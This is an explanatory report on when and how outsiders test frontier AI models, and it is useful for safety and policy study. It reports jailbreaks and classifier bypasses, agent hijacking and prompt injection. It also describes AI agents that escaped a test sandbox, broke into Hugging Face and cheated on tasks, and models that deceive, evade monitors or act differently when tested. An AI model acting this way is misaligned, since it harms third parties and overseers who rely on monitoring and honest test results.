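To find out what a model could do for a criminal, testers need a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. Developers make a "helpful-only" model for this purpose. OpenAI explains that such a model gets its compliant behaviour from its own post-training, so it is often a sibling of the main model rather than an earlier stage of it.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a helpful-only model to a panel of specialists, who worked through biological scenarios they had devised from beginning to end. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Refusals by the public version could have hidden the model's capabilities.

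The UK government's testers want this kind of access routinely. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a helpful-only model as well as the version intended for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. Developers are more cautious about granting such access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are ready or nearly ready for public release, and grants deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

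OpenAI says that testing an early version of a model without safeguards can help to assess new risks from increased capability, but won't necessarily expose gaps in the safeguards it plans to add. For example, suppose a tester gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer learns that it has to keep customers from getting that answer, but not whether its planned filter will recognise the question, particularly if somebody asks it in Welsh or spreads it over ten messages.

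Early findings can also go out of date before anybody acts on them. Ahmad and colleagues note that later versions may have better abilities or new safeguards. But early results can inform the first rounds of post-training, when the developer can still change a lot about the model. Finding a dangerous ability in an early version is probably more informative than finding none, because post-training may bring out abilities that the early version seemed to lack. OpenAI doesn't recommend one version for every purpose, and its testers may try several during a campaign.

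Testers can look for jailbreaks, harmful advice and dangerous abilities in a nearly final model, which is close to what the public will get. Until recently, outsiders often tested at this point, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The model may still change before release, though, and Charnock and colleagues observe that if testers take longer, the version they examined may differ too much from the one customers receive.

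A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results at any stage, but this matters most when the results will inform a release decision. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing the model's remarks about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies can't run this experiment.

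Testers who only read a model's reasoning can miss signs of evaluation awareness. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to internal activity, unedited reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards, even when the model under test is almost finished.

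### The full product

In the full product, the software around the model also affects the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for the software that lets a model carry out a task, for example by giving it tools, tracking its work and letting it retry after a mistake. Whether an ability shows up at all can depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant parts of its earlier work. In another set of hacking exercises, UK AISI raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest amount tested.

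Some flaws appear only when the parts of a product work together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, beginning with prototypes. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and they repeated the process. Tests of the complete product found settings that let harmful material go in or come out without triggering moderation, which tests of the model alone could not have found.

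CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate the user on other websites and control the computer systems the agent could reach. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

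Testing the full product does not show what the model could do if its safeguards failed, because when a filter blocks an answer, the tester can't see how dangerous the answer was. To get around this, OpenAI switched off selected safeguards for UK AISI, including the system that bans accounts. This made testing more efficient, but it also gave the testers an advantage that criminals would not have. UK AISI concluded that, towards the end of the testing, anyone developing an attack that worked across the whole system would first set off many warnings and eventually lose their account.

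### Inside the company and after release

To test a model during internal deployment, outsiders need to know what it can do, what it can access inside the company, and who monitors it. They might check whether an AI agent exceeds its instructions, or whether the company's monitoring fails to detect it when one does.

METR, a non-profit research organisation, tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one very hard to shut down.

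METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that one of its researchers spent some weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving model and attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, the way they can read a model's reasoning. This kind of exercise can expose weak supervision, but it can't show in advance what millions of users will ask the model to do.

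Developers still rarely give outside testers access to models they are using internally, and their own rules don't always fully cover this use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models the company has released. It applies the assessment to internal models only in some cases, and then for risks that result from getting around human oversight.

After release, anyone can test the product, and invited testers no longer have to guess which safeguards will be in place. But testers also discover harms later, perhaps after customers have encountered them. Ordinary customers usually can't switch off the filters, and Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits on their questions may leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics. Researchers who want to repeat a test also need access to the old version after an update has replaced it.

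A developer that lets people download and alter its model has to consider their changes as well as its own updates. Before releasing gpt-oss, one such model, OpenAI trained copies of it for misuse to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the method and evidence instead of repeating the costly training, and their comments led OpenAI to change the final procedure.

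The stages compare as follows.

| Stage | What testers receive | What they can find | What they are likely to miss | Who usually has access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and environments | Datasets, practice tasks, filter logs | Dangerous material, scoring programs that reward cheating | How the model will behave | The developer; embedded evaluators in a few new arrangements |
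| Checkpoints | Unfinished copies of the model | When a skill or bad habit appears | Abilities that later training brings out; gaps in future safeguards | The developer; some invited testers |
| Capable model before safeguards | A helpful-only version | Dangerous abilities that refusals would hide | Whether the safeguards will hold | The developer; government institutes and selected specialists |
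| Nearly final model | A model with trained refusals, sometimes with its reasoning | Jailbreaks and harmful answers | Behaviour that the model shows only outside tests; flaws in missing filters or tools | The developer; invited testers and government institutes |
| Full product | The model with its filters, tools and monitoring | Gaps between the parts, hijacking through tools | Abilities that the safeguards conceal | The developer; invited testers and government institutes |
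| Internal deployment | Internal models and information on their use and monitoring | Agents that exceed their instructions, weak supervision | How the public will misuse the model | The developer; a few outside assessors |
| Released model after updates | The public product as it changes | Flaws that customers face, including those from new features | Harm in time to prevent it; abilities behind the safeguards | Anyone with an account; invited testers may see more |

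Some assurances need evidence from several stages. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to say about a model's tendency to undermine people's control over it: training did not encourage it, strong tests found no sign of it, the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and people would notice it in the model's reasoning. Even an excellent test of the final model could not settle the first or third. An assessor would also have to study the model's training and the records of its internal deployment.

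### Testing when the risk changes

Testers can't run every test at every stage, so they need a way to decide when to test. In its account of early lessons, UK AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, when risk may have risen enough to matter. It describes this as more sophisticated than its approach at the time, which was a mix of tests before and after release.

One such point comes when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, which may happen during training. Another comes when the developer changes a released product, for example by adding web search, letting the model read longer documents, training it for a specialised field or letting customers train it further. The last comes when someone outside the company publishes a new jailbreak or better software for turning a model into an agent, which can raise the risk even if the developer has changed nothing.

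The timing of a test could considerably affect how long a good result stays useful. A chatbot that does well in a June test may start reading web pages in September, and the June test provides very little evidence of how it will respond to instructions hidden in those pages.

UK AISI was also trying out a way to match testing effort to risk. It starts with quick automated tests. If the results suggest an important rise in ability, specialists do more testing by hand. A large jump or a worrying result leads to full expert red teaming, perhaps with a study of how much the model helps people do a dangerous task. The first step is the weak point, because if the automated tests miss a danger, the later testing may never happen. UK AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how reliably the quick tests predict the results of the more intensive ones.

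UK AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer will release. Testers could then start sooner, but they would need to show that the two models are that similar. UK AISI says that how to define similarity and how to validate the results are both open scientific questions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a capability threshold, or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically instead of waiting for each release. Testing on regular dates doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but a tool added just after one assessment could go untested until the next. A sensible schedule would probably include both regular tests and tests after important changes.

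### Assessing a training run

Testing at intervals still doesn't show how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders examine post-training, including the data, the checkpoints and the developer's decisions. They would mainly look for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The concern is that signs of scheming may no longer be visible by the end of training.

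The proposal has three tiers, each with its own risk to trade secrets. Some secrets, such as a huge collection of training examples, are valuable only in bulk. A developer can protect those by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. Other secrets, such as a clever training method, can be explained in a few sentences. An evaluator who learns one can remember it without copying any data, so developers have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements.

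In the first tier, outsiders test checkpoints without seeing any training data. They can send a fixed set of tests for the developer to run, or query the checkpoints directly over a connection the developer provides. Apollo Research prefers direct querying because evaluators can follow up on anything odd they see. Evaluators need the model's unedited reasoning, possibly a lot of it, and a competitor could use that reasoning to train an imitation. The competitor would need a large amount, so limiting how much data can leave the developer's computers should help. If the developer runs the tests, it also has to check the outsiders' code for anything harmful before running it.

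In the second tier, evaluators would inspect the training data: the examples the model imitated, the environments in which it practised, the programs that scored it, and records of its attempts. Only with these records can evaluators tell whether a model that behaves badly in a checkpoint test also did so during real training and was rewarded for it. They may also learn whether the cause was one bad dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or an incentive present in hundreds of environments.

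This tier carries the greatest risk to secrets, because evaluators need to know a good deal about the training method to understand the records. Apollo Research therefore suggests small trials. If two neighbouring checkpoints differ sharply in how much they reason about their grader, the developer could share only the data it used between them. It could also give evaluators access to an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or run the evaluators' searches itself and send back scores and a few examples. The last option protects secrets best but makes it harder for evaluators to improve their searches.

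In the third tier, evaluators review the developer's decisions, using a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. For instance, a developer that finds the model cheating to get high scores can fix the scoring program and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began, or it can continue training and add examples of better behaviour. Either may be reasonable. But if the developer adds examples of nicer-looking reasoning every time it sees something alarming, it may train the model to look innocent. Someone who examined only the data could miss that pattern.

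Apollo Research expects this review to be much easier to arrange than a data inspection, since the developer can black out parts of the log. That seems plausible, although even a few lines of such a log could reveal a valuable method. A harder problem is that nobody has established how much correction of this sort is too much, so evaluators would have no standard for judging the log.

Developers already do some of this themselves. Outsiders could begin with tests that developers run on their own checkpoints, which Apollo Research thinks developers should try immediately. Developers and outsiders would need to work together on methods for the deeper inspections. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became normal. It also concedes that it is unclear how to test correctly for a scheming model, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one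 emerge outside experiments.

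## Does testing earlier prevent harm?

Earlier testing has probably prevented some harm, but mainly where the developer had time to act on the testers' findings and was willing to do so. There is little evidence beyond companies' accounts of their own tests and a handful of incidents, most of them from 2026. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of early and late testing. A proper comparison would require training the same model twice, with testers working on one copy throughout its training and on the other only shortly before release. This would be very expensive for a frontier model.

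People who favour early testing claim that early findings leave time for repairs, that some harm happens before release, that later training can hide a flaw, and that testing alongside training need not delay the product. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

### Time for repairs

Before releasing a model, developers test it, fix it and test it again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They can repeat this cycle more times if they start earlier.

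Suppose, as an invented example, that one round of finding a flaw, fixing it and retesting takes two weeks. Fourteen days' notice then allows one round, and three months allows about six. If each round removes a fixed share r of the remaining flaws, the share of the original flaws still in the model after k rounds is (1 − r)ᵏ.

| Notice before release (illustration) | Complete two-week rounds | Flaws remaining if each round removes half | Flaws remaining if each round removes a fifth |
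|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 weeks | 3 | about 13% | about 51% |
| 3 months | 6 | about 2% | about 26% |

Real rounds are less regular. Testers tend to find the easy flaws first, and a repair can create a new flaw. Two weeks may also be too short for a round. UK AISI estimated that its quick automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, and that full expert red teaming could take several weeks. If the red teaming took four weeks and the repair and retest another two, each round would take six weeks, so three months would allow two rounds and 14 days would allow none.

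Outside testers often get less time than that. Some told Axios that they now have days to study a model before release, down from weeks, according to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, which wastes some of that time.

The calculation assumes a fixed release date, but a developer can always move it. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. These tests came late but still kept the model from the public. By contrast, none of the older exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had stopped a release.

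Early notice therefore matters most when a developer is reluctant to postpone. A company that has promised customers a date will be tempted to release the model with a hasty patch, while one that is willing to wait can repair a flaw whenever it turns up, though the delay costs it money. GPT-6.1 Astra may not be typical, because OpenAI made its decision after a summer of serious incidents had given it unusually strong reasons to be careful.

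### The safeguard tests published in 2025

The best-documented examples of early testing mostly concern safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems.

According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two institutes attacked several early versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to detect and stop jailbreaks. They could see the scores the filters gave each message and practise on an unprotected model before moving on to better defended ones. OpenAI similarly let UK AISI see the written reasoning of the models that monitor for biological misuse.

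| System and testers | When they tested | What they found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI) | Early versions before release, then later versions | Text falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the material could get past the filter | Patched the weakness |
| Anthropic's classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI) | The same period | A universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different requests | Redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
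| OpenAI's biological safeguards (UK AISI) | Prototypes from May 2025, continuing through two releases that summer | More than a dozen weaknesses, some in the settings of the whole product | Changed the product and its enforcement, and retrained some filters |
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | Early access, then the released product | Two flaws that could together let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed them within one business day |

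Anthropic's redesign is good evidence that some flaws take time to fix. Blocking only the jailbreak that the testers had built would have left similar attacks working, so the company changed the underlying structure. Such a change is presumably much easier before release. However, Anthropic does not say whether the institutes found this flaw before or after release, only that they found flaws at both stages.

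OpenAI is clearer about the timing. Its staff met UK AISI about once a week from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Early access is supposed to allow this repeated cycle of attack and repair, which UK AISI believes made the full system substantially stronger.

The ChatGPT Agent flaws are weaker evidence for early testing, because OpenAI repaired them within a day of hearing about them. But if a criminal had found them first, a fast repair would have helped only after somebody noticed the attack. CAISI's early access may also have helped the team find the flaws later, since the team used it to learn how the product worked.

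All of this evidence comes from two companies' accounts of successful work with their own governments. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, and UK AISI both referred readers to the companies' posts. Neither post compares these products with products that weren't tested early, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Still, UK AISI probably could not have helped strengthen the prototypes if it had received only the finished product.

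Anthropic has since withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI was to receive the model only later because access was limited to selected US organisations. A later review could still find problems, but UK AISI lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

### Do late repairs cost more?

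People often argue for early testing by citing a rule from software engineering that a defect costs up to 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, did much to popularize the rule. His textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on data from large projects of the 1970s. If engineers misunderstand what a customer needs, they may design, build and test the wrong thing before anyone notices, and then have to redo all of it.

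In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. Many presentations credit another version of the rule to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Laurent Bossavit, who has traced the origins of several pieces of software folklore, could not find a published study behind that version.

The more recent *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later repairs did not consistently or substantially take more effort than prompt ones. The teams in those projects followed an unusually disciplined method, which may have made late repairs easier. The safest conclusion is that late repairs sometimes take a great deal of effort, especially when other work depends on the mistake, but often do not.

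It is unclear how far this applies to AI models. A developer can sometimes deal with a model's bad behaviour by adding a filter late in development, with fairly little work. But if the model has learned to cheat because of a faulty scoring program, the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training done since then, which grows with every week that the fault goes unnoticed.

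Apollo Research is sceptical that saving developers money is a selling point for its own assessments, although catching a broken scoring program a few days earlier could save a developer a lot. Developers already look for faults that make a model less useful, and they know their own systems better than any outsider. They have less reason to look for faults that leave the product working well.

The cost of repair is also a poor measure of harm. A flaw that takes an hour to fix could do great damage before anyone fixes it, and much of the damage may fall on people who have no dealings with the developer.

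### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model might endanger people outside the company while it is still on the developer's computers. This makes it different from a car, which its maker crash-tests before sale because the danger begins when people drive it.

METR describes three ways in which this could happen. Someone could steal the model and use it without safeguards. An employee could misuse it for ideological reasons or personal gain. Or the model could pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. A test held just before release comes too late for all three if the company has already used the model for months.

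The risk of theft makes training a model hard to reverse. A company can end most of the risk from public or internal use by withdrawing the model or telling its employees to stop using it, but a thief can still steal the model as long as the company keeps a copy.

Early tests help a developer learn how dangerous a model is and decide how well to guard it and whom to trust with it, but they do not by themselves stop a thief or a malicious employee. METR recommends stronger security and monitoring as well as earlier tests, and says companies should at minimum test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also says tests before release are probably necessary, because they can prevent harm by customers.

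When METR published this, the danger from a misbehaving model inside a company was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026 it happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and exchange messages. Many were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

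OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that agents that seldom gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, had turned to increasingly risky methods.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

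Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued after the break-in that outside testing should happen during training. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. On this view, testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem in time.

Hobbhahn is clearly right about the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI never meant to release that research model, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it.

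The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a more complicated case because OpenAI did release it. Agents running on it repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier checkpoints and other OpenAI models, and reported on 9 July that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. The break-in at Hugging Face began two days later. Apollo's finding may still have been correct, because Apollo was looking for covert pursuit of the model's own goals, whereas these agents were mostly trying to pass a test. They also had fewer safeguards than customers' versions have.

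OpenAI's records suggest that earlier testing could have helped. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that both attempts to get around the limits of the practice tasks and forbidden communication between agents had become more frequent as training went on. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of it. Somebody who compared checkpoints in May and June might have noticed the trend.

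People had noticed some of the behaviour, however. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Under the illustrative two-week cycle above, the company had time for three rounds of repair after the first warning, or one after the second. When OpenAI opened a security investigation in early July, the leaders in charge did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The company repaired the damaged system and resumed the tests.

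OpenAI therefore had early findings but did not use them well. Its response includes clearer rules about who may stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Monitoring might have prevented the break-in without any earlier tests. OpenAI has programs that read its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them during these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The version available at the time would probably have done somewhat worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

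Outsiders have not yet established when the behaviour began. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July, after most of the training OpenAI described. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and interview staff. Until investigators do this, the claim that checkpoints would have revealed the danger rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

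### Flaws that later training might hide

The third argument for early testing is that a model may still have a flaw at the end of its training but no longer show it. Apollo Research worries about this most in the case of scheming. It says a scheming model would escape detection in its final form only if it avoided obvious misbehaviour whenever its developers could catch it, and its reasoning was so obscure that they could not work out what it would do in other situations.

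If either condition fails, testers can find the problem in the finished model, and checkpoints are less important. If both hold, testers might still find the flaw in an earlier checkpoint, when the model may have been clumsier or its reasoning easier to follow. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, though it thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training. Scheming could also stay hidden at every stage, in which case neither kind of test would help.

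The argument is more plausible because models are getting better at recognising tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn reported test-awareness rates of 1% to 2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of more training. But if a model gets better at recognising tests as it trains, it could behave better in tests without behaving any differently elsewhere.

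Testing an early version can reveal bad behaviour. In 2025, Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. This gave Anthropic a warning before release. The finding does not show that the final model would have hidden the behaviour, because later training is normally meant to remove such faults.

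Testers would need to distinguish a repaired model from one that has learned to hide its bad behaviour. The improvement would be suspect if the finished model behaved better than the earlier checkpoint only when a task contained clues that it was a test. A fall in bad behaviour is not suspicious in itself. Apollo thinks a rise and later fall in how often a model ignores instructions is weaker evidence of hidden scheming than the same pattern in long-term goals or attempts to gain power.

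The possibility that a finished model conceals scheming that was visible earlier in training is so far mainly a reason to test checkpoints. Nobody has published a case in which testers saw scheming arise in a checkpoint during ordinary training and then showed that the finished model was concealing it.

### Testing while training continues

Developers object to outside tests shortly before release because the product has to wait for them. A two-week test that starts when the model is ready delays release by two weeks, but the same test on a checkpoint with two months of training left need not delay it at all. Apollo Research therefore expects that its training-run assessments won't slow releases, and suggests keeping them separate from the release schedule at first, while evaluators learn how to do them.

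This is reasonable as far as the testing goes. But the finished model still needs its own test with its final safeguards, so early testing can shorten the last wait but not remove it. Testers also use computing power and take up the time of engineers, who are already rushed, according to Apollo.

A serious finding may delay the product whether it comes early or late. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to security and safety work, which it says came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". If the company had acted on the first warnings in May, it would probably have had to pause some work then too. An earlier pause might have been shorter, but no developer has published figures to show this.

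Developers are already running some of their own tests earlier. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that they are investing in tests they can use throughout development. Outsiders are starting to test earlier too. The first assessments under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, which Mowshowitz quotes, focus on models during training and internal use.

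### Why an early result may not last

Critics can fairly say that an early version is not the finished product. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much about behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. This is a problem even for finished models, and testing an early version adds another difference between the test and real use. Early testers may also spend time on faults that later training would have removed. The Claude Opus 4 snapshot followed instructions too readily, which made deceptive behaviour easy to find and may have drawn attention away from subtler problems.

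The answer depends on the purpose of the test. If a developer wants to know whether its staff can safely use a checkpoint next week, that checkpoint is the right version to test because it is the one they will use.

Later training can also undo a fix. Suppose testers find in March that a model cheats on programming tasks, and the developer corrects it. If training in April rewards cheating in some new way, the cheating may return. OpenAI's agents were rewarded for forbidden shortcuts, which suggests this is a realistic worry. Developers can address it by repeating the March test on later checkpoints and still having people search the nearly final model for new faults.

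Neither objection is a good reason to wait until the end to test, but both mean that a developer shouldn't use a clean result from March to justify a release in June.

### When the tests do the harm

A more troubling objection is that testing can itself harm people outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety test, and other tests have gone wrong in 2026 for simpler reasons.

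SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had reached real computer systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In one case, harmful software from an exercise ran on real machines. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in a test by Irregular, an outside testing company. The model had been told it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of an invented target. Irregular later found that one fault in a single test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed.

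Three cases in 141,000 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but developers run a great many tests. At the same rate, ten times as many runs would produce about 30 cases. The rate would change with the models and the test conditions, so this is only a rough guide to the risk of testing more.

Early tests may be riskier than late ones because the developer often has not finished the safeguards or has switched them off to see what the model can do. After the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT. But an early training checkpoint may be less capable of escaping than the finished model.

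Some of these accidents were avoidable. Irregular made a mistake in setting up its test, and checking for an open internet connection beforehand should catch such mistakes. The agents in OpenAI's own test escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which are harder to guard against. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but building a secure box for something much smarter than its builders is hard.

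Giving up the tests would not remove the danger, because a model that can break out of a test may also be able to break out of the environment in which employees use it. It makes sense to treat testing a capable model as dangerous in itself. Before the test begins, another team can attack the empty test environment to check whether it is secure. During the test, someone with the authority to stop the agents needs to watch them. According to SC Media's commentary, customers should be able to find out afterwards which of their tests used a faulty setup, so evaluators need to record how they configured each one.

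## Why should outsiders test a model as well as its developer?

People who want outsiders to test AI models usually argue that developers have weak incentives to look for flaws that would delay a product, that the public can't check what developers say about their own tests, that outsiders bring skills developers lack, and that many different testers find more kinds of flaw than a few similar ones. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claims about checking and skills fairly well. Evidence about incentives is harder to find, because people outside a company seldom learn why it didn't look for something.

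### Incentives and trust

Micah Zenko, an American national security researcher, studied red teams in armies, intelligence agencies and businesses for his book *Red Team* (2015). He argued that institutions are bad at judging their own work, even when their members are honest. Members gradually adopt the institution's assumptions, and anyone who sees a problem may keep quiet because the people who made the plan also decide who gets promoted.

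AI developers also face commercial pressure, which is one reason Apollo Research doubts that they will search carefully for scheming that customers wouldn't notice. But developers have reasons to look for flaws too, since they can lose customers over a scandal, and they sometimes publish bad news about their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. A company that cared only about appearances would have left these findings out. But OpenAI released the model the same day, so the disclosure is little evidence of how it would handle findings that would delay a release. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which is better evidence that a developer's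 own staff can stop a release.

Even an honest developer may be unable to prove its honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that many details of a model's safeguards are confidential for good reason, and that only an expert can interpret the rest. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper therefore proposes that outside experts examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, instead of "companies 'checking their own homework'".

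Data & Society, the New York research institute that published the interviews by Singh and colleagues, argued in its policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023) that red teaming can't replace outside audits or assessments of how a system affects the public. A company may find and fix every flaw on its own list without giving the people its system harms any say in what goes on the list.

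Outside testing still requires the public to trust the tester, so it is an improvement only if the tester is free to report bad news.

### Skills and variety

Even a willing developer can't easily judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct if the correct answer is classified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outsiders may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised fields, where a developer may lack both the data and the experts.

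Outsiders can also use the same expertise at several companies. Apollo Research points out that detecting scheming requires different skills from building a product, and no developer gains a commercial advantage by being good at it. An outside group can spread the cost of this research over many clients, but only if many developers give it access. Outside groups can also compare companies. METR assessed four companies in its pilot study of internal AI agents, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and compared its hacking abilities with those of leading American models.

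Variety among testers can matter more than their number. Suppose a model's safeguards fail only in Welsh, and a tester who doesn't speak Welsh has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. If 20 such testers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A single Welsh speaker with a 50% chance would do better than all 20. Adding more testers helps much less if they all tend to try the same things.

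UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) warns that safeguards can fail when a capable model understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not, because an attacker can then hold a conversation that the monitor can't follow. A developer could hire people with the right knowledge, but it would first have to realise which knowledge it was missing. That is probably the best reason to invite outside testers whom the developer would not have thought of hiring.

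### What developers do better

A developer's staff know their own model best and can test it at a scale few outsiders can afford. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector. She sees this as a reason to fund independent research, but it also means most people who could test a frontier model well already work for a developer.

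OpenAI's work on prompt injection shows the advantage of testing by the developer. OpenAI trains its models to resist attacks invented by its automated attacker, GPT-Red. It reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. An outsider could have found some of the weaknesses but couldn't have trained the model to resist them. To avoid overrating its own models, OpenAI also took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

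Developers also worry that outside testing could expose their secrets, but its advocates reply that other companies manage this risk. Financial auditors see results before investors do, chip factories hold the designs of competing clients, and security firms have access to critical software. The comparison is fair, though those industries have had much longer to work out their rules.

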